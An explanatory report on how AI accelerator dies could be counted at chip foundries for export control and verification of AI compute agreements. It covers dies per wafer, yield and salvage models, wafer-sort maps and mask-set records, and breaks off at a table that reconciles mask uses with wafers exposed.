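# Counting AI Accelerator Dies at Chip Foundries

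## What is there to count at a chip foundry, and why would anyone count it?

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, and the world's data centers hold millions of them. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and most other companies that design accelerators own no chip factories. They order the silicon from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs in large plants called fabs. Only a handful of fabs can make the most advanced chips, so nearly every powerful accelerator comes from one of them. Governments and researchers have therefore asked whether somebody could count the chips there.

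Four foundries matter for such a count. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's accelerators and took 75% of foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung, in South Korea, came second with 6% and is also one of three large makers of the fast memory that accelerators need. Intel, in the United States, mainly manufactures its own processors and is not among the ten largest foundries in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). SMIC, in China, had 5% of revenue and manufactures for Chinese designers, including Huawei.

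These shares mix old technology with new, and accelerators need the new. Foundries sell their technology in generations, called process nodes, with names such as "7 nm", "5 nm" and "3 nm". The names once tracked a real length on the chip but no longer do. On TSMC's 3 nm process, neighbouring transistor gates sit more than 40 nanometres apart. Within one company, a smaller number means that more transistors fit on a square millimetre, but between companies it is a rough guide at best. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), part of its Foundry Due Diligence rule, covers logic chips from the "16/14 nanometer node" or below. It also covers any chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface where older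 ones lie flat, so renaming a node would not exempt a chip that uses them.

At the advanced nodes TSMC's lead is wider than its overall share suggests. Nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025*. In that quarter Counterpoint Research gave TSMC 72% of the whole market, Samsung 7% and SMIC 5%. Suppose that Samsung and SMIC had earned every dollar at those advanced nodes, which they certainly did not. TSMC would still have had about four fifths of the advanced business. (Intel's production for itself falls outside all these figures.)

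TSMC's lead may shrink. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, relayed reports in December that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung as a manufacturer. For now, though, counting only TSMC's dies would still cover most of the world's accelerators.

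### From design to shipment

A die is one rectangular piece of silicon that carries one copy of a design. NVIDIA's B200, a data-center accelerator, contains two large dies that work as one chip. The industry calls dies chiplets when they are designed to be joined this way inside one package.

NVIDIA's engineers spend years designing a chip, then send TSMC the layout as a data file, a step called tape-out. TSMC uses the file to make a mask set, several dozen patterned plates that its machines use to print the design onto silicon, layer by layer. The designer pays for the set, which often costs more than ten million dollars at a new node, and the foundry keeps it on site.

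NVIDIA then orders wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Blank wafers enter the fab in lots, usually of 25, and each lot has one identifier. Machines coat, print, etch and clean each wafer in more than a thousand steps, which takes three to four months at an advanced node. About sixty dies of the B200's size fit on a wafer. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts TSMC's capacity target for its 3 nm process alone at 165,000 wafers a month, or 6,600 lots of 25.

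At the end of the line, in a step called wafer sort, probes test every die electrically while the wafer is still whole. Some dies always fail, and the share that works well enough to sell is called the yield. A saw then cuts the wafer apart. The good dies go straight to packaging or into a die bank, a stock of finished dies that the designer can draw on months later.

Packaging joins the two compute dies to each other and to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data much faster than ordinary memory. TSMC does much of this work itself, using a technique called CoWoS. Other dies go to an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), a company that packages and tests dies for others. *Business*, a part of NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026, lists SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as the company's memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors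 that assemble, test and package its final products. After a final test, the accelerators go to server makers, distributors and cloud companies.

Possession and ownership change hands separately. Contracts determine when ownership passes, but companies seldom publish them, so the last column gives a common pattern that may not hold in every case.

| Step | What exists | Who holds it | Who usually owns it |
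|---|---|---|---|
| Design and tape-out | A layout file | Designer, then the foundry too | Designer |
| Mask set | Patterned plates | Foundry | Varies; the design on them stays the designer's |
| Wafer processing | Wafers in lots | Foundry | Foundry, as work in progress |
| Wafer sort | Wafers with a map of good dies | Foundry or a test company | Foundry until delivery, then designer |
| Dicing and packaging | Dies, then a package with HBM | Foundry's packaging plant or an OSAT | Designer, unless the foundry sells the finished package |
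| Final test | A working accelerator | OSAT or other contractor | Designer |
| Shipment | A product | Server maker, distributor or cloud company | The buyer |

NVIDIA may own a B200 for weeks without any of its staff touching it. TSMC can report what it handled, but if another company packaged the dies, the number of accelerators made from them will be in that company's records, not TSMC's. The name on the order can also mislead. For example, Google has designed its TPU accelerators with Broadcom, and Broadcom has placed the orders at TSMC.

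### Dies, accelerators or computing power

One could count compute dies, packaged accelerators or total computing power. US export rules measure computing power as total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies, summed over all the processing units on the chip. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800.

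US export controls use the same number. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines 3A090.a, the control-list entry for the most powerful AI chips, to cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic silicon.

The B200 is far over that line. NVIDIA's published speed for it, about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, gives a TPP of 36,000. A thousand B200s therefore contain 2,000 compute dies and total 36 million TPP. The H200, an older NVIDIA product, has a single compute die and a TPP of about 15,800, so a thousand of them contain 1,000 compute dies and total about 15.8 million TPP. The two batches are equal by number of accelerators, but the B200 batch is twice as large by number of dies and 2.3 times as large by TPP.

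In a real batch, the die and accelerator counts may not match, even when each is correct for its date. Suppose TSMC finishes 2,000 good B200 dies in March. None of them is in a finished accelerator yet. By June there might be 900 accelerators, because packaging ruins a few dies and others are waiting in a die bank for memory.

The sensible unit to count at the fab is the compute die. Each HBM stack in a B200 is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die, so the package holds more than seventy pieces of silicon, only two of which do the computing. Until recently, a foundry count could ignore the memory and base dies because memory makers produced them in their own plants. But TrendForce now lists HBM base dies among the new advanced orders at Samsung's foundry, so a foundry that reported every die bound for an AI accelerator would include some that do no AI computing.

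A foundry can supply the number of dies from its own records. Converting dies into accelerators requires knowing how many dies go into each package, and converting accelerators into computing power requires knowing their speed, which normally comes from the designer's data sheet. Each conversion brings the count closer to what a government cares about but makes it depend more on what other companies report. The difference between a die and a packaged chip also matters in law, because the US thresholds apply to the whole chip. In the original January 2025 text of the Foundry Due Diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a customer could order a modest-looking die and then hire an OSAT to package it into a product above the limit.

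### Why count at the foundry?

A foundry's production count could help the United States enforce its restrictions on sales of powerful accelerators to China. Since January 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, a category that includes the H200 but not the B200. Total shipments of such a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The seller supplies the unit numbers, which officials could check against the foundry's count. Counts could also help verify international agreements to limit AI computing, which some researchers have proposed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors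 visit fabs to establish how many chips they produce, as inspectors already visit chemical plants under the chemical weapons treaty.

The first reason to count dies at the foundry is that there are few sites to inspect. The newest nodes depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Wasil and colleagues argue that an inspector who finds these machines can tell roughly what the site is able to make, and that the number of machines or the floor area sets an upper limit on its output. Inspectors can calculate this limit without trusting the foundry's books, but it is loose because the same machines also print phone processors. Fabs without these machines still need to be counted, since SMIC has made 7 nm chips with older equipment.

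Slow production also makes a count more useful. Wafer processing takes three or four months and packaging usually adds some weeks, so a count of wafers in progress can be used to forecast what will reach the market. A large secret batch would also be awkward to fit in. TrendForce found that TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, so an undeclared order would probably delay a declared one, and the customer whose chips were late would want to know why.

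Counting accelerators gets much harder after shipment. They pass through distributors and server makers to buyers in dozens of countries, and exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes them on, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. The US government has already acted on this reasoning to some extent with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which CSIS describes the fabs as the main collectors of information about chip designers. That rule remains in effect, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), while the government has stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a scheme from the same month for licensing accelerator exports worldwide.

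A foundry doesn't know everything about the chips it makes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described several of the gaps when it wrote the rule. A foundry can confirm at once which node it used, but a contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. Even with the file, engineers find it hard to work out how fast the finished chip will run. If an OSAT does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished chip.

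A count of current production also leaves out every accelerator that shipped before the count began. An agreement to limit a country's total computing power would have to cover those too, through old production records or searches of data centers.

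## Can wafer orders be turned into a number of working dies?

Foundry orders are mostly counted in wafers. The number of working dies from an order depends on how many dies fit on each wafer and what share of them work. How many fit can be calculated to within a few percent from the dimensions of the wafer and die. The share that works depends on how clean the fab's process is and how many faults the designer will tolerate, and companies rarely publish either.

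Anyone without access to the order book has to estimate even the number of wafers. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by a likely price per wafer. For the first quarter of 2025, this gives 244,000 wafers at 3 nm across all customers, while the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 215,000. By the last quarter of the year, the two estimates were only 4% apart. A foundry's own records would remove this error, so the rest of the calculation assumes the number of wafers is known.

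### How many dies fit on a wafer

The standard estimate of the number of whole dies on a wafer is

N = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. That alone is too high, because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so its edge cuts through some of them. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, is a rough count of the dies lost this way.

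NVIDIA's H100 data-center accelerator has one compute die, with an area of 814 mm² according to NVIDIA's H100 white paper. On a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies. For a 100 mm² phone chip, it gives 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640. Losses at the wafer's edge reduce the potential number of dies by more than a quarter for the H100 and by less than a tenth for the phone chip.

The result is approximate. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compares several such formulas with exact counts and gives coefficients that make them accurate for dies of different sizes and shapes. The formula also ignores the saw lanes between dies and the unusable margin at the wafer's edge. Epoch AI assumes a 3 mm margin, which lowers the H100 figure from 63 to 60. According to Semiconductor Digest, the test structures that the foundry uses to check its process usually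 fit in the saw lanes but sometimes take up whole die sites. One lost site is 1.6% of the sites on an H100 wafer and 0.16% of those on a phone-chip wafer.

Saw lanes and margins differ between foundries and nodes, so the trade site AnySilicon advises designers to get the final number of dies per wafer from the foundry. An inspector could do the same, because the foundry needs the exact layout of dies before it can print any wafers. The layout normally stays the same for every wafer of that product.

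### How many of them work

A speck of dust or a flaw in one printed layer can ruin a die. Engineers describe a process by its defect density, D, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects fall independently and at random, the share of dies with none is

Y = exp(−DS)

This is the Poisson yield model. The product DS is the average number of defects per die, so a larger die is more likely to contain at least one. *SIAM* (2021), a paper on simulating chiplet-based AI hardware, estimates manufacturing costs by combining this model with the dies-per-wafer formula.

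Suppose D is 0.1 per cm² for both the H100 wafer and the phone chip wafer. An H100 die covers 8.14 cm², so it has 0.814 defects on average. About 44% of the H100 dies have no defects, so 28 of the 63 are good. A phone chip die has 0.1 defects on average, so about 90% have none and 579 of the 640 are good.

The number of clean dies varies by chance from wafer to wafer, so *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) treats it as a random quantity. A typical wafer of H100 dies would have 28 clean ones, give or take 4. Over 1,000 wafers, this random variation shrinks to less than half a percent of the total. An error in D remains however many wafers are counted, because it shifts the count for every wafer in the same direction.

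Real defects also tend to cluster. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* shows how to allow for this by letting the expected number of faults itself vary from chip to chip. One common version leads to the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + DS/α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering, and as α grows the result approaches the Poisson figure. Clustering raises the yield because five defects on the same die ruin only that die, instead of up to five. With α = 3 the H100 wafer has 31 clean dies instead of 28, and with α = 1 it has 35. The phone-chip wafer gains only about one die at α = 3. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, describes this formula as one of the two most widely used.

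Another refinement is to count only a die's critical area, the part where a defect would do damage, as *CATCH* (2025) does in its cost model. This matters little for compute dies, which are dense with circuits. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) treats the whole area of a logic die as critical, but only 15% of passive silicon.

The choice of model usually matters less than the value of D, which TSMC does not publish. In April 2025 it showed a chart comparing the defect density of its 2 nm process with that of earlier nodes at the same stage, but gave only relative levels, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. A year later, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) relayed a similar statement, that yields were improving faster at 2 nm than they had at 3 nm. TSMC's chart showed defect density falling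 steeply from a few quarters before mass production to more than a year after it, so a yield figure from a product's first months would undercount the following year's working dies.

*Wafer-scale Computing* (2023) puts TSMC's older 7 nm process at 0.09 defects per cm² and estimates a yield of around 60% for a 510 mm² die. The Poisson formula gives 63%. The 0.1 defects per cm² used in the examples above is therefore realistic for a mature process, but a new node could have a much higher defect density.

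Published yields are hard to use without the die size. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) mentions reports that yields on Samsung's 2 nm process had reached the mid-50s in percent, but gives no die size. If that figure came from a 100 mm² phone chip, the defect density D would be about 0.6 per cm² under the Poisson model, and fewer than 1% of H100-sized dies would be free of defects. The negative binomial model with α = 2 would give about 7%. Estimates of SMIC's yields, covered in a later section, need the same caution.

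### Selling dies with faults

A die with a defect can sometimes still be sold. The H100's full die has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the calculations. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the faster SXM5 version of the H100 has 132 of them switched on, and the slower PCIe version has 114. Both use five of the six possible memory stacks and 50 of the 60 megabytes of cache. Neither version needs a perfect die, so NVIDIA can switch off several broken SMs and still sell the die, a practice the industry calls salvage.

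NVIDIA does not publish how many dies it saves this way, but the number can be estimated roughly. If 85% of defects land in parts of the die that NVIDIA can switch off, the other 15% land in parts with no spare, such as control circuits, and still ruin the die. The effective defect density then drops from 0.1 to 0.015 per cm², and the yield rises from 44% to 89%. The wafer gives 56 sellable dies, twice the 28 that have no defects. If NVIDIA could switch off only half of the defects, the wafer would give 42 sellable dies.

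This calculation assumes that a die remains usable no matter which few SMs are defective. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses a more careful method, which simulates random faults across a chiplet's modules and then checks whether the working modules can still reach one another. An outsider would need a detailed plan of the chip to do this for a real product.

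Here are the same estimates for cleaner and dirtier processes, using the Poisson model and 63 dies per wafer:

| Defects per cm² | Dies with no defects | Sellable dies if 85% of defects can be switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 49 |

Salvage makes the count much less sensitive to the defect density. From the cleanest process in the table to the dirtiest, the number of perfect dies falls by more than two thirds, while the number of sellable dies falls by about a sixth. The count depends more on how much of the chip can be switched off and how slow a product the designer will sell. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, writes that dies unable to run 132 SMs reliably can still become PCIe cards with 114. A designer might also add a slower version a year after launch and start selling dies it had written off.

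These decisions affect computing power as well as the number of dies. NVIDIA's preliminary speeds for the two H100 versions were 1,000 and 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which give TPPs of 16,000 and 12,800. Two identical wafers can therefore provide different amounts of computing power, depending on how the designer sorts the dies.

An inspector who saw only an order for 1,000 H100 wafers would have to accept any figure from about 28,000 to 56,000 working dies as plausible, even if they knew that D was 0.1. The order does set a firm upper limit of about 63,000, which may be enough for an agreement that caps total production. It is much weaker evidence that no dies were diverted, because a foundry could understate its yield and keep the undeclared working dies.

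### A recent two-die accelerator

The range is just as wide for newer products. NVIDIA's Rubin, the successor to the Blackwell generation that includes the B200, joins two compute dies in one package. Each die is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 858 mm². HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts them at around 800 mm² each, about the size of the B200's dies. NVIDIA's July 2026 description of the chip gives Rubin 224 SMs but does not state how many the two full dies contain, so it doesn't show how much room there is for salvage.

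About 64 dies of 800 mm² fit on a wafer. NVIDIA has not published the yield of its B200 dies, but Epoch AI's estimate is between 40% and 70%, most likely around 60%. At those yields, a wafer gives 26 to 45 good dies, enough for 13 to 22 two-die packages. Epoch AI also assumes that 65% to 95% of the packages work, which leaves 8 to 21 accelerators per wafer.

TSMC's recent packaging figures are better. Chang and Chao report that TSMC says yields exceed 98% for a CoWoS package 5.5 times the size of that maximum exposure. If Rubin packages match that yield, and Rubin dies yield about as well as Epoch AI assumes for the B200, a wafer makes 12 to 22 accelerators. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the dies.

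### Counting from wafer-sort records

Wafer sort measures the yield, so the foundry or its test contractor does not need to estimate it. The tester gives each die a bin number based on its test result. Bin 1 might mean a fully working die, bin 10 an open circuit and bin 11 a short circuit. For an accelerator, other bins would record how many SMs work or how fast the die runs. A wafer map lists the position and bin of every die on the wafer.

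Packaging plants receive these maps as data files, which their equipment uses to find the good dies. If a map were wrong, the plant would join bad dies to expensive memory. A foundry that kept a false map for inspectors would therefore also need a true one for production.

To count the dies, one adds up those in sellable bins on every map. An order for 1,000 H100 wafers could by itself mean anywhere from 28,000 to 56,000 dies, but the maps give a specific number, such as 54,317. They also reveal some errors. If the tester probed a wafer twice, two maps carry the same wafer identifier. If a wafer left the fab but has no map, somebody can look for it.

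An inspector still has to decide which dies to count as working. The designer usually chooses which bins to sell, so the foundry may know that 9,000 dies fell into bin 4 but not whether they will become products. The inspector could ask the designer, or could count every die that works well enough to be useful and accept a total somewhat above sales. The second option is safer if the worry is diversion, since a die that NVIDIA rejects for running slowly could still be used to train a model.

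Another company may also hold the maps. In Epoch AI's account of NVIDIA's production, testing and dicing take one to four weeks after TSMC delivers the logic dies. If a contractor does this work, the foundry's records may show only how many wafers it shipped, and the inspector would need to match those wafers with the contractor's maps.

### From dies made to accelerators sold

Even an exact count of good dies will differ from the number of accelerators that reach customers. *Chiplet Actuary* calculates the overall yield of an ordinary chip by multiplying the yields of the wafer, the die, the packaging and the final test. Wafer sort measures the die yield. According to the paper, simple multiplication no longer works for chips made from several dies, because the manufacturing steps are more complicated.

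The wafer yield allows for scrap. Wafers break, and a machine fault can spoil a whole lot before anyone notices. Fabs therefore finish fewer wafers than they start, so a count should use finished wafers and require a record of each one the fab threw away. Fabs also run engineering lots to test a new design or a process change. Many dies from these lots work, and some go to customers as samples, though they may never appear in a sales record. Engineering lots make up a small share of production once a product is established, but they can be nearly all of it before launch.

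Chip designers may also cut orders when demand falls, or ask the foundry to hold wafers partway through production and finish them later. An order book from January may therefore be a poor guide to what the fab finishes in June.

In a growing market, the dies finished in a quarter will always outnumber those in the accelerators sold that quarter, even when nothing goes wrong, because accelerators are sold weeks after their dies are finished. Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with a range of 8 to 14, although its *FAQ* gives 12 weeks. Adding the time in the fab gives five to seven months from the first processing step to the sale. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Chang and Chao. If die production grew at that pace, a delay of 10 to 12 weeks would make the count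 of finished dies 12% to 15% higher than the number in accelerators sold.

Dies held in a die bank or finished accelerators without a buyer can make the delay much longer. In January 2026 NVIDIA held $8.8 billion of unfinished products and another $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at production cost. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished products had already reached packaging, so the rest would mainly be logic dies waiting to be packaged.

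Export controls have created some of the largest stocks. When the United States restricted sales of the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, in April 2025, NVIDIA wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI converts this to 600,000 to 700,000 accelerators, nearly two quarters of H20 sales at the earlier rate. It also cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. A count based on sales would have missed these accelerators, while a count at the fab would have included their dies months earlier. To reconcile the two counts, an inspector would need regular stock figures from the designer and its packaging contractors.

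Packaging losses are permanent. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* assumes that each die attached to a package has a 99% chance of a good connection. At that rate, about 90% of B200 packages would work, because each has ten attached parts. Small failure rates also add up within a single die. *Wafer-scale Computing* describes a research project in which more than 99.99% of individual connections were good, but each chiplet had over 2,000 of them, so only 81% of chiplets bonded without a fault.

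Epoch AI assumes that nobody can recover the dies from a failed B200 package. If 10,000 good dies go into 5,000 packages and 90% of those work, the manufacturer gets 4,500 accelerators and loses 1,000 good dies. This loss depends on the packaging technology and its age. Epoch AI estimates yields of 95% to 99% for the older form of CoWoS, which the H100 uses, and lower yields for the newer form in Blackwell. Early problems with the newer form lasted until a mask change in late 2024. Chang and Chao mention reported yields of about 90% for Intel's competing EMIB-T. Anyone counting dies at the fab needs packaging records to tell destroyed dies from diverted ones.

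The table lists these errors, calculated for an H100-sized die where die size matters. The entries for scrapped wafers and engineering lots are rough guesses, because foundries rarely publish those numbers.

| Source of error | Approximate size | Do wafer-sort records remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer, from the formula | About 5% | Yes |
| Unknown defect density, without salvage | 12 to 42 good dies out of 63 | Yes |
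| Salvage | 1.4 to 4 times as many sellable dies, with the largest gain where defects are common | Mostly, if the designer says which bins it sells |
| Scrapped wafers | A few percent | Yes |
| Engineering lots | Small in volume production, large before launch | Only if the lots are labelled |
| Changed orders | Anything up to the whole order | Yes |
| Time from finished wafer to sale | 12% to 15% in a fast-growing market | No |
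| Die banks and unsold accelerators | Up to about two quarters of a product's sales | No |
| Packaging losses | 2% to 35% | No |

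## What do mask sets and production records show about a die?

Wafer maps give the number of good dies on each wafer, but counting AI accelerator dies also requires knowing which design each wafer carries. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. The mask set is the best guide to a wafer's design, because a wafer can carry only the patterns that its masks print on it.

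### From layout file to mask set

A finished layout is a file containing billions of shapes, sorted into layers. Before tape-out, the designer checks the shapes against the foundry's design rules, which set the narrowest lines and gaps that the process can print reliably. TSMC supplies these rules as files that run inside the designer's software. The designer also compares the shapes with the circuit diagram. The foundry usually repeats the rule check when the layout arrives. A chip can pass all these checks without anyone at the foundry learning what it is for.

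The customer also fills in a form. *System and method for customized tape-out requests for integrated circuit manufacturing* (Tsao, Feng and Tseng, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes an online version. The customer enters a company name, a contact person, an order number, a product, a process technology and the number of metal wiring layers. The customer must also say, for example, whether the chip needs a certain kind of capacitor, because the answer determines which optional masks the foundry must make. The examples all concern manufacturing options, not the chip's use. Since then, export rules have given foundries legal reasons to ask for more information.

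Fine shapes blur when light projects them onto a wafer, so engineers distort them in advance so they print correctly. TSMC makes these changes itself for advanced masks, according to its *Mask Services*, and SMIC engineers describe automating a similar in-house process in Tech Design Forum's *A methodology of integrated post tape-out flow for fast design to mask*. A machine then draws each layer onto its own mask with an electron beam. This took an average of 8.3 hours per mask with one common type of machine, according to a 2018 survey of ten mask makers summarised by Semiconductor Digest.

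An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. TrendForce relayed a report that Samsung's 3 nm process has 20 extreme-ultraviolet mask layers and that the number would rise to the high twenties at 2 nm. Older lithography machines print the remaining layers. According to a reader's comment on SemiAnalysis, which is weak evidence, TSMC's 5 nm process uses about 50 masks in addition to its extreme-ultraviolet masks, which number in the teens. A mask set costs over $1 million at 28 nm, over $10 million at 7 nm and nearly $40 million at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *The dark side of the semiconductor*. Few designers will pay that for a small batch, so a leading-edge node should have far fewer mask sets than TSMC has products.

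TSMC makes masks in its own shop, which it calls the world's largest mask-making operation. Other chipmakers buy some or all of their masks from outside companies. The supplier receives a specification for each mask and delivers the mask with a certificate, so a second company has a record that the mask exists. When a foundry makes its own masks, it holds all the records.

### Linking each wafer to its design

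A fab uses software called a manufacturing execution system to direct lots from machine to machine. Critical Manufacturing's *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor* (2024), a vendor's paper, lists things manufacturers must manage for a single product, including the sequence of steps, the recipe for each machine, the masks and the limits that measurements must stay within. The software uses each lot's product code to select the masks and recipes. The code is linked to an order, and the order to a customer account.

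Test results go into the same system. *System and method for integrating a dispatching system with multiple process lines* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2005), another TSMC patent application, describes software that can store the results after each process and lets staff look up any lot. Newer products can track units smaller than a lot, and Siemens' *Why traceability matters* (2026) advertises tracing down to the individual die.

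The most useful record for counting dies is the history of each mask, also called a reticle. *Method and apparatus for tracking reticle history* (Haskins and Xia, 2007), a patent for AMD, which ran its own fabs at the time, describes a system for recording this history. Whenever a lithography machine uses a mask, the system stores the identifiers of the mask, the machine and the wafer, along with the recipe settings. It can also keep a running total of uses, and it links each mask to its set, its revision and the name of its layout file.

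A patent only describes a possible system, and foundries do not publish what their own systems record. But they have reasons to keep such a log. If dust settles on a mask, every wafer printed with it since the last inspection may have the same flaw in the same place, and engineers need to find those wafers. Customers also expect detailed records. TSMC gives its customers online access to information about the fabrication, testing, packaging and transport of their orders. With records like these, a foundry can look up exactly how many wafers of each design it ran.

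### What the foundry knows and what customers tell it

Knowing how many wafers carried a design is different from knowing what the design does.

| Fact about the die | Where the foundry gets it |
|---|---|
| Size and shapes on each layer | The layout file and the masks |
| Process node | The recipes it ran |
| Wafers ordered and finished | Its order and lot records |
| Function | The customer's description, or inference from the layout |
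| Performance | The customer's specification, or a test program the customer supplies |
| End product | The customer |
| True owner | Contracts and customer checks |

The foundry can measure everything in the first three rows itself, but it relies on the customer for most of the rest. TSMC similarly said in its annual report for 2024, quoted by the Taipei Times (2025), that its place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about who uses the final products and how.

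A die's layout does not determine its performance, because it does not fix the clock speed. Suppose an engineer finds 100,000 units on a die, each able to multiply and add 16-bit numbers once per clock cycle, which counts as two operations. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, the die performs 300 trillion operations a second and meets the US threshold of 4,800 TPP. At 1.2 billion cycles a second, its TPP is 3,840, and only the separate test for computing power per square millimetre could bring the chip under export controls. The masks are the same in both cases. The clock speed depends partly on the voltage and cooling of the finished product, and the designer can limit it after the die has left the fab.

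Some physical features suggest that a die is an AI chip. It may be close to the largest size a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with a grid of identical computing blocks and wide memory connections along its edges. If TSMC also does the packaging, it can see high-bandwidth memory being placed beside the die. Chips for network switches and servers can share some of these features, so the features are better for choosing which designs to ask about than for determining what those designs are.

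A foundry is better placed to assess a die if it or an affiliated company did the layout. TSMC's annual report lists 29 design-center partners and eight "value chain aggregators", which offer services from design to production. TSMC is the largest shareholder in one of these aggregators, Global Unichip. A layout team usually starts from a list of the chip's logic gates and connections, and has to make the circuit run at a target speed. It therefore has the number of computing units and the intended clock speed, which are the two numbers needed to estimate TPP. It also generally knows what the main blocks do.

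When an outside design-service company lays out a chip, the foundry could know less about the chip's owner, even though the design-service company knows more about the chip. That company's contract may forbid it to share the details, even with the foundry. It may also place the wafer order itself, as Broadcom has for Google's TPUs, so the foundry's customer account is in its name.

Ready-made blocks can help a little. TSMC offers customers its own blocks as well as its partners'. If a design includes a TSMC memory interface, for example, TSMC can know what that part does without analysing anything the customer drew.

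### Where one mask set is not one design

Some designs have several mask sets, so counting sets can overstate the number of designs. High-volume products need duplicate masks, and engineers often fix a fault by replacing only a few masks. NVIDIA changed Blackwell's masks in 2024, for example, without creating a new accelerator. If the foundry gives the revised set a new number, a count that treats each number as a design would show two designs, each with part of the production. Grouping all copies and revisions into one family avoids this error. Each revision still needs its own entry within the family, since a wiring change could switch on a previously unused block.

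The opposite problem arises when several designs share one mask set. TSMC's CyberShuttle service does this for prototypes so that customers can split the cost of the masks. Europractice, a broker, sells space on shared wafers for one TSMC process in blocks of at least 25 mm². At the maximum exposure size of about 858 mm², a wafer has room for roughly 60 full exposures, so a design that appears once in each exposure gets about 60 copies per wafer. To count the dies of each design, the foundry has to multiply the number of copies in each exposure by the number of exposures.

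An H100-sized die nearly fills an exposure, so sharing matters mainly for small chiplets. TSMC also offers private shuttles, which a customer might use to put several of its own designs on one mask set. If such a set went into volume production, a count that assigned every wafer to a single design would be badly wrong.

A designer could also order the same wafers under two product codes because they will go into different packages or to different markets. A search for lots under the accelerator's code would miss those under the other code, but a search by mask set would find both. The designer could evade the mask-set search by submitting the same layout twice and paying for two sets. The layout files might then have different names, but standard software can compare the shapes in the two layouts directly, and the designer would find a match hard to explain.

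A design may also run at two fabs, each with its own copies of the masks. TSMC links its mask services across sites and uses a common manufacturing system, so it should be able to combine the records. In the arrangement that Lee and colleagues describe, a lot can leave one production line for a few steps on another and then return, and the software for either line can track it throughout. Adding the two lines' totals could therefore count those wafers twice. Counting each wafer identifier once, where the wafer finishes, avoids double counting.

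If the two fabs belong to different foundries, their design rules differ, so the designer needs a separate layout for each. The mask records will not connect the two versions. The total die count can still be right, but only the designer can confirm that the two versions are the same product.

Masks can also outlast the order they were made for. TSMC checks its masks for ageing and damage, and *Mask Service*, from the Taiwanese foundry UMC, describes controlled storage and regular inspections to extend mask life. A designer could therefore restart production of an old accelerator without a new tape-out, so it would not appear in a list of this year's tape-outs. The register has to cover every surviving mask set, including idle ones, and give each set's total number of uses at the start and end of each period. The foundry should also record any mask it destroys.

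### Matching the two sets of records

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a designer orders an 800 mm² die, and about 64 fit on a wafer. The foundry declares that 400 lots of 25 wafers, 10,000 in total, went through the first wiring layer in one quarter. An inspector picks that layer because every wafer needs it once. The foundry has three masks for the layer, two identical copies and a revised version.

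| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses of the first copy | 6,150 |
| Uses of the second copy | 2,900 |
| Uses of the revised mask | 1,180 |
| Total uses | 10,230 |
| Repeat exposures of the same wafer | 180 |
| Different wafers exposed | 10,050 |
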